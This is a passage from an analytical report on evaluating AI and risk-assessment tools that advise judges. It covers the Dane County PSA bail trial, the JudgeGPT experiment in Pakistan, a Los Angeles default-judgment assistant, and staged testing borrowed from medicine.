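| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% | +2 points (not significant) |

The printout would have lowered our defendant's chance of going home without paying from 58 to 45 percent. But most of the change was towards small bail amounts. Large bonds, which are the most likely to keep someone in jail, hardly became more common.

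The PSA did not reduce new arrests. In cases with the PSA, 28 percent of people had at least one new arrest before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in cases without it. Missed hearings, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the two groups either. Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA did neither good nor harm.

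"No effect" is slightly too strong, because no trial can rule out a very small effect. If hearings continued at the first year's pace, there were about 5,700 over the 30 months, and the margin of error on the one-point difference in new arrests would be a little over 2 points. A fall of more than about 1.5 points is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

### Why decisions moved but outcomes did not

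Danser and colleagues offer two explanations and call both best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted badly in Dane County. People with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones, and the scores for new arrests and violence were no more predictive. If the scores barely separate risky people from safe ones, a commissioner who follows them more closely will not make much better decisions.

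This evidence is weaker because it comes only from people who spent at least one day out of jail, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. If the commissioner kept the least reliable high scorers in jail, the PSA would look less accurate than it is.

The other explanation is that bail itself changes very little. Some people will come to court and stay out of trouble whatever the commissioner decides, and others will miss court or break the law regardless. Bail can only change the outcome for people who would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. Danser and colleagues estimate that these people are about 5 percent of those arrested.

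If that is right, the lack of effect is unsurprising given how few decisions changed. The PSA moved about 130 of every 1,000 people with a new-arrest score of 5 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail stops 5 percent of those 130 from misbehaving, the stricter decisions prevent misconduct by six or seven people, or less than 1 percent of the group. More lenient decisions for people with low scores would offset some of that. A more accurate risk score would not necessarily help either, because the people most likely to misbehave may not be the ones bail would stop.

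The interim data fit this account. By Imai and colleagues' counts, 23 percent of people given cash bail were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 29 percent of people given a signature bond. Cash bail did not prevent all new arrests, since many people pay it and go home.

The 5 percent figure is less certain than the main results because the trial randomised the PSA but not cash bail. The commissioner decided who got cash bail, so estimating its effect requires assumptions about how he chose. When Imai and colleagues estimated such effects from the interim data, they added a check for facts that the commissioner knew and the researchers did not, such as the contents of the police officer's sworn statement.

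Neither explanation accounts for the unchanged number of days in jail, which does not depend on whether the PSA predicts well or bail deters anyone. Likelier reasons are that many people can pay $500 or less, and that stricter decisions for some defendants offset more lenient ones for others. Circuit judges could also revise bail later in the case, and few of them looked at the printout when they did. The county also had little room to become more lenient, since 72 percent of people arrested between 2012 and 2016 had received only signature bonds.

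The lab plans to check both its explanations in other places. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the lab's work on the PSA in Polk and Linn counties, Iowa.

### The county keeps the PSA

Dane County decided to use the PSA for everyone before it had the trial's results. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that assessors would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, seven months before the interim report and four years before the final one.

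The final results did not change this. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as something commissioners may use. Keeping a tool that does no measurable harm is defensible, but the county has to pay two full-time assessors to produce the scores.

The Dane County Community Justice Council's undated web page *Pretrial Subcommittee Initiatives* credits the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements" with more releases and less use of money bail. The combination may well have had those effects, but the trial gives no reason to think that the PSA printout contributed much. The county also brought hearings forward, sent text reminders and gave citations in place of some arrests. It has since won a place on a national programme that will help it review its whole pretrial system over 12 months, according to WisPolitics' *Dane County selected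 for strategic pretrial planning project*.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

The PSA could have improved the commissioner's decisions even though arrest rates did not change. For example, it could have reduced the number of false positives, meaning people given cash bail who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Researchers need to count false positives to test this, but they can't do so directly because of the selective labels problem.

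*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers still can't know the number of false positives in each group, but they can calculate the difference between the groups exactly from the data they observe.

Group 0 is the group without the PSA, and group 1 is the group with it. In each group, *FN* (false negatives) is the share of people who got a signature bond and then had a new arrest, and *TN* (true negatives) is the share who got a signature bond and had no new arrest. Researchers can observe both. *FP* is the unknown share of false positives.

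Everyone who would have no new arrest on a signature bond gets either a signature bond, and is a true negative, or cash bail, and is a false positive. So *TN* + *FP* is the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The commissioner's decision does not affect that share, and since chance formed the groups, it is the same in both, apart from random variation:

*TN*₁ + *FP*₁ = *TN*₀ + *FP*₀.

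Rearranging gives the change in false positives:

*FP*₁ − *FP*₀ = *TN*₀ − *TN*₁.

In words, each harmless person who no longer gets a signature bond must now be getting cash bail. Adding the change in false negatives gives the change in all errors:

(*FN*₁ − *FN*₀) + (*TN*₀ − *TN*₁).

All four of these quantities are visible in the data.

Suppose a hypothetical trial has 1,000 cases in each group. Without the tool, 700 people get signature bonds and 200 of them have a new arrest, which leaves 500 true negatives. With the tool, 680 people get signature bonds and 185 of them have a new arrest, which leaves 495 true negatives. False negatives fall by 15 and true negatives fall by 5, so false positives must rise by 5. The tool therefore prevents a net 10 errors per 1,000 cases.

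The answer does not depend on how many people would have been arrested again if everyone had received a signature bond. The table shows the calculation for three possible values of that number.

| People who would have a new arrest, per 1,000 | False positives without / with the tool | All errors without / with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 / 255 | 450 / 440 | −10 |
| 350 | 150 / 155 | 350 / 340 | −10 |
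| 450 | 50 / 55 | 250 / 240 | −10 |

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how bad a court considers each error. If a false positive (needless cash bail) is *ℓ* times as bad as a false negative (a new arrest), the change in total harm is −15 + 5*ℓ, so the tool reduces harm only if *ℓ* is below 3.

The same sum can be done for Dane County using Imai and colleagues' counts. Of the 948 people in cases with the PSA, 202 got a signature bond and were arrested again, and 503 got one and were not. Of the 943 in cases without it, the figures were 211 and 494. Per 1,000 cases, the PSA group had about 11 fewer false negatives and 7 fewer false positives, or about 17 fewer errors in total. But the margin of error on this simple calculation is about 73 per 1,000 in either direction, so the PSA could have prevented a fair number of errors or caused some.

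Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of these data and adjusted for age, charges, criminal record and other recorded facts, which usually makes such estimates more precise. They found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, overall or separately for men, women, white people and non-white people. Hanson agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when he could see it, but he did not become noticeably better at choosing when to override it.

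Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results, from 1,891 cases, as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final analysis. The results come from part of the same trial as the final report, so they do not separately confirm it.

### An assumption the trial may have broken

The derivation assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the design guarantees their assumptions, but some details in the interim report suggest that it does not.

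The commissioner could send people to the county's pretrial services office for supervision while they waited for trial. According to Greiner and colleagues, staff there followed the recommended level of supervision in cases with the PSA, unless the commissioner set a different one, and used their own judgement in the rest. MDRC (2023) also lists caseworkers among those who received the scores for the randomised cases. Two similar people with signature bonds could therefore get different supervision depending on their case numbers. Defendants also heard the commissioner discuss their scores, which might have influenced how some of them behaved.

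This could distort the count of errors. Suppose that in the invented trial, better supervision prevented 10 new arrests among people who had the tool and a signature bond. Those 10 people would move from false negatives to true negatives. The method would then count 10 fewer false negatives with the tool and, because true negatives rose by 10, also 10 fewer false positives. The resulting bias of 20 errors, twice the number of arrests prevented, would make a tool that causes 10 additional errors appear to prevent 10.

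Nobody has shown that supervision had an effect of this size in Dane County. The problem affects only the claim that the quality of the commissioner's bail decisions stayed the same. It does not affect the final report's comparison of new arrests, because supervision is part of what the county adopted and its effects belong in that comparison.

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of an error also has a limitation. It considers only what a person would do on a signature bond, and counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again if released that way. If cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 percent of people, most of these "correct" decisions do not prevent a new arrest.

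### The PSA alone and a language model alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how well the court would have done if it had simply followed the PSA's recommendations. No group in the trial worked this way, so the researchers can put limits on the difference this would have made but cannot calculate it exactly.

Suppose a commissioner gives 700 of 1,000 people signature bonds. The tool would have demanded cash from 200 of these people, of whom 60 went on to have a new arrest and 140 did not. The tool would also have given signature bonds to 80 of the people from whom the commissioner demanded cash, and nobody knows how those 80 would have behaved. Following the tool would create 140 false positives and remove at most 80, so false positives would rise by somewhere between 60 and 140. It would remove 60 false negatives and add up to 80, so false negatives might fall by 60 or rise by 20.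 The tool certainly produces more needless cash bail, but its effect on false negatives remains open. (These numbers are invented.)

The real data showed a similar pattern. When the commissioner decided without the PSA, his decisions differed from what it would have recommended in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, and in those cases the PSA tended to be harsher. Following it would have produced substantially more false positives but no clear change in false negatives. It would also have significantly increased total errors for non-white defendants.

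The comparison again depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 for *ℓ*, which measures how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. The commissioner was clearly better than the PSA when *ℓ* was at least 1.78. Below that, neither was clearly better. A court that thinks a new arrest (a false negative) is four times as bad as a needless restriction (a false positive) has an *ℓ* of 0.25, so the trial does not show whether the commissioner or the PSA is better by that court's standard.

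The researchers then looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the person had a violence flag. This rule would have reduced the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

Finally, the researchers tested a large language model in place of the PSA. They gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the facts that go into each person's PSA and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the commissioner and produced substantially more false positives, this time in every group they examined. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

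The test is weak evidence about language models in general. Meta first released Llama 3 in 2024, and the article does not specify which version the researchers used. The commissioner also had much more information than the model, because he had read the police account and listened to both lawyers. The test shows that this model, given a few facts about age, charge and record, was a poor substitute for him.

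### Why another study found the opposite

In Dane County, the tool alone did worse than the commissioner, while in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool alone. The two studies made different comparisons, so their findings need not conflict. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as issued, however strict they were. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm when it released the same share of defendants as that judge.

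An invented example shows how the same tool can fail the first test and pass the second. Of 1,000 defendants, 600 have a 10 percent chance of being arrested again if released on a signature bond, 250 have a 30 percent chance and 150 have a 50 percent chance. The tool ranks them correctly, but its policy rule requires cash from all 400 people in the two highest-risk groups. The judge requires cash from only 150 people, 60 of whom would have been arrested again on a signature bond.

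| Who decides | People given cash bail | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 150 | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Tool, at its own strictness | 400 | 250 | 60 | 310 |
| Tool, at the judge's strictness | 150 | 75 | 135 | 210 |

With its own cutoff between a signature bond and cash bail, the tool makes 70 more errors than the judge, almost entirely because it requires cash from many more people. If it requires cash from only the 150 people it rates riskiest, it makes 30 fewer errors than the judge. Both rows use the same scores, and only the cutoff differs.

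That line comes from the policy rule, which Dane County's officials wrote. The poor result for the PSA alone therefore partly reflects the county's grid, and a more lenient grid might have done better with the same scores. The distinction between the scores and the grid hardly mattered in the mid-Atlantic city, because the tool's recommendations were about as strict as the judges' decisions.

This removes the contradiction, but it does not show that the PSA would have predicted better than Hanson at his own level of strictness. The PSA seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County, and Hanson usually had more information than the judges in the other city. The trial also mostly covers one commissioner, Hanson, who may have been as good as the few judges in the other city who beat the algorithm. The studies also counted different errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues' main results concern new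 arrests after a signature bond, whereas Angelova and colleagues included missed hearings and counted anyone who left jail before the end of the case as released.

Researchers could test this with the Dane County data by moving the cut-off on the PSA's scores until it recommended cash bail as often as Hanson required it, then calculating the same limits on the difference in errors. If the PSA still did worse, its strictness would not explain why.

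## Trials of generative AI assistants for judges

A generative AI assistant writes a new answer to whatever a judge types, so it is harder to say what advice a judge received than with the PSA, which gives every commissioner the same kind of printout.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe what they call the first large field experiment with a generative AI assistant for judges. They built a chatbot called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts and gave it to some judges but not others. They report that judges used it, especially after a course on using it, and that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases without drawing more appeals. The evidence on use is good, but the evidence that the tool caused the rise in resolved cases is much weaker than the size of the trial suggests.

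Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its trial courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024, so even a modest gain in speed would matter.

### How JudgeGPT answers a question

Suppose a judge asks whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. JudgeGPT turns the question into search terms and searches 128,292 past rulings and 943 statutes, which the researchers had split into passages of about 750 words. A standard formula ranks the passages by how well their keywords match the search terms. JudgeGPT adds the ten best matches to the judge's question and sends them to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which writes the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages so the judge can check them.

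The model also has hidden instructions to cite only the cases it has been given. This should reduce invented citations, but doesn't guarantee that the ten passages are the right ones. Keyword search finds text that resembles the question, so a judge who asks for precedents for dismissing an injunction will tend to get rulings that dismissed one, and may not see rulings that decided the opposite.

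The GPT-4 models were several generations old by the time the paper appeared in July 2026. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to grade the judges' writing. A current model would probably make fewer legal mistakes, but those that remained might be harder to spot in a more polished draft. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how judges would fare with today's models.

### Three groups of judges

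The trial included 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. All of them had volunteered.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT account | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Each course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and were repeatedly told to check its answers against the sources. The targeted group was much larger because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, wanted more judges to take that course.

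Comparing the second group with the third should show the effect of access to the tool, and comparing the first with the second should show the added effect of the targeted training. A trial that gave one group both the tool and the training, and the other group neither, could not separate these effects.

### What judges used it for

Mehmood and colleagues report a fourfold difference in use. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had typed more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with general training had typed fewer than 50. The gap in total prompts is even larger, but many judges in the targeted group had their accounts for almost a year longer.

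Use of JudgeGPT later declined. In March 2025, 52 percent of account holders (692 of 1,326) logged in at least once, compared with 15 percent (234 of 1,531) in May 2026. These figures include a few test accounts and court secretaries. Judges in Kentucky and Travis County also gradually returned to their old habits after receiving a new tool, but judges who stopped using JudgeGPT may have switched to a better chatbot.

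In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of judges in the control group said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training and access to JudgeGPT raised that share by 13 percentage points. The trial therefore partly compares JudgeGPT with ordinary chatbots, and may understate the difference between using AI and not using it.

The researchers had a language model sort the conversations by task. The table shows the average across 805 judges.

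| Task | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving the judge's own text | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 12% |
| Advice on how to decide a case | 8% |
| Summarising or answering questions about a document | 4% |
| Other | 5% |

Targeted training led judges to use AI assistants more for improving and summarising text and less for general legal questions. The judges seem to have followed the course's warning that a model is especially likely to invent answers to such questions.

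A second classification sorted conversations by how much of the judge's own work the tool was taking over. In 18 percent of an average judge's conversations, the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

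Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, which fits most of the conversations. But judges held about 135,000 conversations up to May 2026. If 18 percent of those asked JudgeGPT to do a central part of the judge's job, that would be about 24,000 requests.

### The rise in resolved cases

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases for each district and year, not for each judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who had been assigned to the first targeted course, in March 2024. They tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases in 2024, relative to their own 2021–2023 record, after adjusting for changes common to all districts and for the number of judges and vacancies.

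Their estimate is 9,239 extra cases a year if the share went from zero to 100 percent. In the median district the share was about 20 percent, which gives

0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases.

That is 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,200 resolved cases a year.

Volunteers were chosen at random for the first course, but the share of a district's judges who got in also depended on how many volunteered. If half the volunteers are drawn in two districts of 20 judges each, the share is 25 percent where ten volunteered and 5 percent where two did. A district where half the judges sign up for an evening course on AI may also have an energetic chief judge or a new case management system, and either could speed up its work in 2024. The analysis does not adjust for the number of volunteers.

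A cleaner test would compare districts that had the same share of volunteers but where, by chance, the draw sent more judges to the course in some than in others. The first draw left 492 volunteers without access until September 2024, so the researchers should have the data for this.

The paper measures exposure as the share of judges who were trained, but its summary statistics list a median of 0.20 and a maximum of 48, and a share cannot exceed 1. The mistake may be only in the table, or some districts may have entered the analysis with a count of judges instead of a share. The estimate's margin of error is only about 1,200 cases, which would be surprisingly small for a true share in 118 courts of very different sizes.

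If counts were included by mistake, they would greatly affect the results. The national total of resolved cases rose from 3.3 million in 2023 to 5.0 million in 2024. The analysis adjusts for this rise by subtracting the same number from every district, but large courts gain far more cases than small ones when the national total rises. With a measure that was higher in large courts, the analysis would attribute part of that gain to JudgeGPT.

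The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with how much judges used the tool. In their cost calculation, Mehmood and colleagues divide the 9,239 cases among an average bench of 20 judges. This gives 38.5 extra cases per judge per month, a third more than the usual 115. From March to August 2024, when only the first group had access, the platform recorded about ten conversations per account per month, so each conversation would have had to lead to almost four extra resolved cases. This could happen if one conversation produced a template for many routine orders, but most conversations were about points of law.

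Two checks support the estimate. It stays positive when the researchers leave out any one region, so it is less likely that one very large court explains the whole result. Districts with more trained judges also looked similar to the others before the course. But neither check rules out the possibility that districts with more volunteers started to improve in 2024 for reasons unrelated to the course.

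The paper's claim that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent on running it depends on the same estimate. The calculation assumes that eight judges with the tool can do the work of ten without it, and leaves out the labour costs of building and supporting the tool.

### Two draws combined into one

The published paper presents the trial as one randomisation into three groups. The analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), shows two random draws, each among a different set of volunteers.

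In February 2024, the researchers divided 979 judges into a group of 487 who took the course immediately and a group of 492 who waited until September. Another 580 judges then signed up, many after hearing about JudgeGPT. In October, the researchers assigned 218 of these judges to the targeted course, 180 to the general course with access and 182 to the general course without access.

The paper compares all 1,197 judges who eventually got targeted training with the 182 controls. Only 218 of the trained judges were in the same draw as those controls. The other 979 had signed up months earlier, before JudgeGPT attracted wider interest, and could not have ended up in the final control group.

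The two groups of volunteers differed somewhat. According to *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design*, the judges in the first course rated their confidence in legal research at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 for the controls, and used online legal resources more. The 2026 paper's main table comparing the groups omits both characteristics.

An appendix to the paper makes the comparison separately for each set of trained judges.

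| Judges with targeted training | Increase in frequent AI use compared with the controls |
|---|---|
| First course (487 judges) | 21 points |
| Second course (492 judges) | 7 points (not significant) |
| Third course (218 judges, same draw as the controls) | 8 points (not significant) |

Only the last comparison rests fully on random assignment, and it shows no clear effect on self-reported AI use. About a third of the sample had also dropped out by the follow-up survey, including more of the controls than of the judges with targeted training. The 8-point estimate is too imprecise to confirm or rule out the 13 points in the main result. The platform records are more convincing because they do not depend on judges' self-reports.

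The researchers changed the trial's design. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists publicly record their trial plans, shows that they had held another draw in April 2024. They combined the 492 waiting judges with 205 new volunteers and planned to keep 348 of the combined group as a control group until November. The October plan replaced this arrangement, and all 492 waiting judges received training in September.

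Until November 2024, the trial's summary in the AEA RCT Registry also listed "case disposal rates" as an outcome. That month, a new version replaced them with AI use, perceived usefulness and the quality of written rulings. Case resolution then returned as a headline result in 2026. Mehmood and colleagues explain that working with the judiciary gave them access to administrative data they did not have when they registered the trial. This explanation is reasonable, but it means they chose how to measure case resolution after the trial had begun, so the result is weaker evidence than one from a plan fixed in advance.

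### Did judges decide correctly?

A court could resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly. To check for this, Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals, the quality of written judgments and biased language. None of these directly measures whether a judge reached the right result.

There were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. In districts where the share of trained judges was 20 percentage points higher, the rate was lower by about 0.15 per 1,000, less than 1 percent of the average. This is some evidence that parties did not start contesting rushed decisions. But people appeal when they can afford to and expect to win, so a wrong decision against someone without a lawyer may never reach another court. Appeals also take time, so if a court resolves more cases in December and the appeals arrive in January, that year's appeal rate falls even if the decisions are no better. Data on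 whether higher courts overturned the decisions will not be available for several more years.

To measure writing quality, the researchers collected judgments that judges had submitted as part of their courses. GPT-5-mini compared judgments by the same judge from before and after the course, and picked the better one on clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It picked the later judgment in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 percent for the control group.

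Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of these pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and with the model 71 percent of the time. The model is therefore about as reliable as another lawyer, though random choices would agree half the time. The check does not rule out that the model and the lawyers both rated smoother prose higher, and JudgeGPT can improve the prose of a judgment that reaches the wrong result.

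The improvement is also uncertain. The analysis covers only 259 judges, who may have submitted their better work. Under a test suited to a small sample like this, the results are not statistically distinguishable from no effect (p = 0.19). The same test shows a change in the number of statutes and precedents cited, and the estimates suggest that both groups with access cited fewer. The paper counts these citations but does not report whether they were accurate.

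According to the paper's ethics appendix, access without targeted training may reduce the quality of judgments. The paper's results do not show this. The estimate for judges with access and general training is positive, but too imprecise to rule out a substantial decline.

GPT-5-mini also scored judgments from 0 to 3 for language biased against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Neither score changed significantly. The average score for gender bias in the control group was 0.26, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about 0.16, so a fairly large change could have gone unnoticed. This method also wouldn't detect a judge who wrote in neutral language but ruled against women more often.

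### Reviewing default judgments in Los Angeles

In a Stanford study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that checks paperwork in debt collection cases. This task was narrower, and researchers could work out the right answers.

A court can grant a plaintiff default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases, so usually nobody points out the flaws in a claim. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent had errors that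 the plaintiff should have corrected before the judgment was granted.

The Default Assistant reads the filings, which average 55 pages, and checks seven requirements, including that the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment and that the documents show each sale of the debt from one company to the next. For each requirement, the assistant finds relevant quotes and tables, checks them, and then writes a recommendation. The reviewer can click through to the highlighted evidence in the original file.

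In a study with 66 law students, the researchers randomly assigned help from the AI assistant and compared the students' answers with a reference answer for each requirement. Three trained research assistants had independently reviewed every case, and the reference answer was the one that at least two of them gave.

Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching through documents, errors fell by up to 62 percent and review time by up to 34 percent.

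The 6 percent figure is the gain in accuracy, while the 62 percent figure is the reduction in errors. In an invented example, a student who goes from 90 to 96 percent correct on one requirement gains 6 points in accuracy but makes 60 percent fewer errors (4 per 100 instead of 10). The 62 percent figure is also the best result for any single requirement, so a court should not expect errors to fall that much across a whole case.

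For two of the seven requirements, the study could not show whether the assistant helps people catch defects, because every case in the sample met both. Each case included a valid sworn declaration and evidence that the defendant had agreed to the debt, so the only mistake a reviewer could make on these requirements was to raise a false alarm.

Worledge and colleagues call their test conservative because the students had more time and resources than court staff. An attorney with four minutes per case has more to gain from a tool that finds the right page. But she has less time to open the citations, and might accept a wrong recommendation that a student would have caught. Finding out which effect is larger would require a trial with court staff.

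Earlier experiments with law students, which Worledge and colleagues review, suggest that the type of AI help matters. In one experiment, with 206 students, AI highlighting of important passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In another experiment, 59 students with access to GPT-4 finished drafting tasks much faster, with little or no change in quality.

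### Testing the advice by itself

Researchers can also test a language model without involving a judge, as they did with Llama 3 in Dane County. Such tests show whether the model's advice is sound, but not whether a judge would notice bad advice.

One useful test is to change a fact that should not affect the assistant's answer. Worledge and colleagues replaced defendants' names with names that people associate with different races and genders, and found no meaningful difference in the assistant's accuracy. This is reassuring for a checklist of dates, amounts and addresses, but it is weaker evidence about a model that recommends bail or writes a sentencing decision, where there is much more room for a name to affect the answer.

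The same method could show how much a lawyer's skill affects the advice. Researchers would give the model the same facts and law several times, with a strong argument for one side in some versions and a clumsy one in others. If the recommended outcome changed, the advice would depend partly on who could afford the better lawyer. Default judgments are poorly suited to this test because usually only the plaintiff has filed anything. The lawyer's influence matters more for JudgeGPT, which is instructed to answer from the text the judge provides. A judge who pastes in only one party's submission may get an answer that reflects only that party's case.

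### When there is no recommendation to override

Researchers can count how often judges override the PSA because each case has one recommendation and one decision to compare with it. They can do the same for the Default Assistant, which gives seven recommendations per case. But JudgeGPT may not give any recommendation to compare with the decision. If a judge asks it to explain the law on bail, reads the explanation and then refuses bail, the judge has neither followed nor overridden a recommendation, though the explanation may have determined the decision.

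A judge's agreement with a draft ruling is hard to measure because the draft contains an outcome, a version of the facts, a choice of precedents and the reasons that connect them. A judge may rewrite every sentence without changing the outcome, or reverse the outcome and keep most of the text. If a summary omits that a witness changed her story, the judge cannot correct the omission without reading the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

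The Pakistani trial shows the limits of one possible measure, the share of a judgment that detection software classifies as AI-generated. That share was 15 percent for the controls and about 8 percentage points higher for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training. Because it measures wording, a judge who reached her own decision and had JudgeGPT rewrite it in better English could score high, while one who asked JudgeGPT who should win and wrote up the answer herself would score zero.

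The other measure is the chat log, which shows what judges asked for. The model that classified the conversations was given only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies, so it could not compare replies with final rulings. Judges asked JudgeGPT to do central parts of their work in 18 percent of conversations, but this figure does not measure how often they accepted the help.

A more direct approach is to give judges a mock case file with an AI draft that contains a planted mistake, such as a misstated deadline or a precedent cited for the wrong point, and count how many correct it. Researchers would also need a second group of judges to decide the same case without a draft, to estimate how many would have avoided the mistake on their own. This matters because Worledge and colleagues consider over-reliance most damaging when people accept a wrong answer on a task they would have done correctly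 alone.

Another approach is to vary the outcome of the draft. Half the judges, chosen at random, would get a competent draft that grants bail, and the other half an equally competent draft that refuses it in the same case. Suppose 60 percent of the first group grant bail and 35 percent of the second. The draft's outcome would then have changed the decision for at least 25 in every 100 judges, however much of the text they rewrote. Like Albright's study of Kentucky, this measures whether decisions change when the advice does. The trial has to use mock cases, because a court could not randomly assign the outcome of a real defendant's draft ruling. The judges would therefore know that nobody was going to jail.

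## How to test an adviser to judges in stages

Mock files show how judges respond to advice when nothing is at stake. Researchers need a trial in live cases to learn what happens to real defendants, but if the tool is bad, it will harm some of them before researchers find out. Medical researchers have the same problem with AI tools that advise doctors, and many recommend testing in stages, starting where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

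*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages of testing. Developers check the model on past patients, then on patients from other places and later years. Next they run it on current patients without showing doctors the output. A small study with doctors follows, then a randomised trial, and finally monitoring for as long as the tool is in use. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery*, a review on heart surgery, proposes much the same order.

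The table adapts this sequence to a court. The stopping rules are illustrations, not published standards, and a court would have to set its own before each stage begins.

| Stage | What the court measures | Illustrative reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Past local cases | How well the tool ranks people, and whether its stated risks match local rates | A simple count of past arrests and missed hearings ranks people just as well |
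| 2. Silent running | The same on live cases, plus data errors and disagreement with judges | More than 2% of scores use a wrong record, or the tool disagrees with judges in under 5% of cases |
| 3. Realistic files | Whether judges catch bad advice | Judges are less accurate with the tool than without it |
| 4. Small randomised pilot | Changes in decisions, time per hearing, reasons for overrides | Decisions do not move in the direction the court wanted |
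| 5. Rollout in random order | Decisions, jail days, missed hearings, new arrests | Jail days rise, or the data cannot rule out a 2-point rise in new arrests |
| 6. Monitoring | Changes in data, accuracy and use | Any earlier limit fails on two checks in a row |

People in medicine recommend this sequence more often than they follow it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival. Most devices reach the market because they are similar enough to an older one.

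The count of 34 is probably too low, because the researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) cites a 2022 survey that had already found 41 randomised trials of AI in health care, though some may not have involved authorised devices. Even if the true number is several times higher, most devices have no such trial. Courts can borrow the method from medicine, but they can't cite a long record of hospitals using it.

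### Past cases from the same court

In the first stage, the court takes a few years of closed cases, calculates the score each defendant would have had, and compares the scores with what happened. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for local evaluation of this kind in hospitals. Courts need it too, because the success rate for defendants with the worst failure-to-appear score is quite different in Montana from the rate in the figures Calaveras County uses.

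The test cases should be more recent than any the developers used. A random sample from the same years resembles the training data too closely, so it makes the tool look more accurate than it will be on next year's cases. The court also needs enough people at each score. If 54 of 100 people with a score of 6 are arrested again, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 400 people, it is about 5.

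A court can test a generative AI assistant on closed cases in which several lawyers, working separately, agree on the right answer. The cases should be unpublished or newer than the model's training data, because otherwise that data may include the ruling the model is supposed to work out.

Past cases can't show how judges will respond to the advice, and they include outcomes only for people whom judges released. *AI as an intervention* recommends a partial remedy called off-policy evaluation, which uses old decisions to estimate the results of a different rule. In the simplest version, researchers keep only the cases in which the judge did what the tool would have recommended, and give extra weight to the kinds of case in which that was rare. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the outcome. Bail court records usually don't, because the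 judge also heard from the lawyers.

### Silent running

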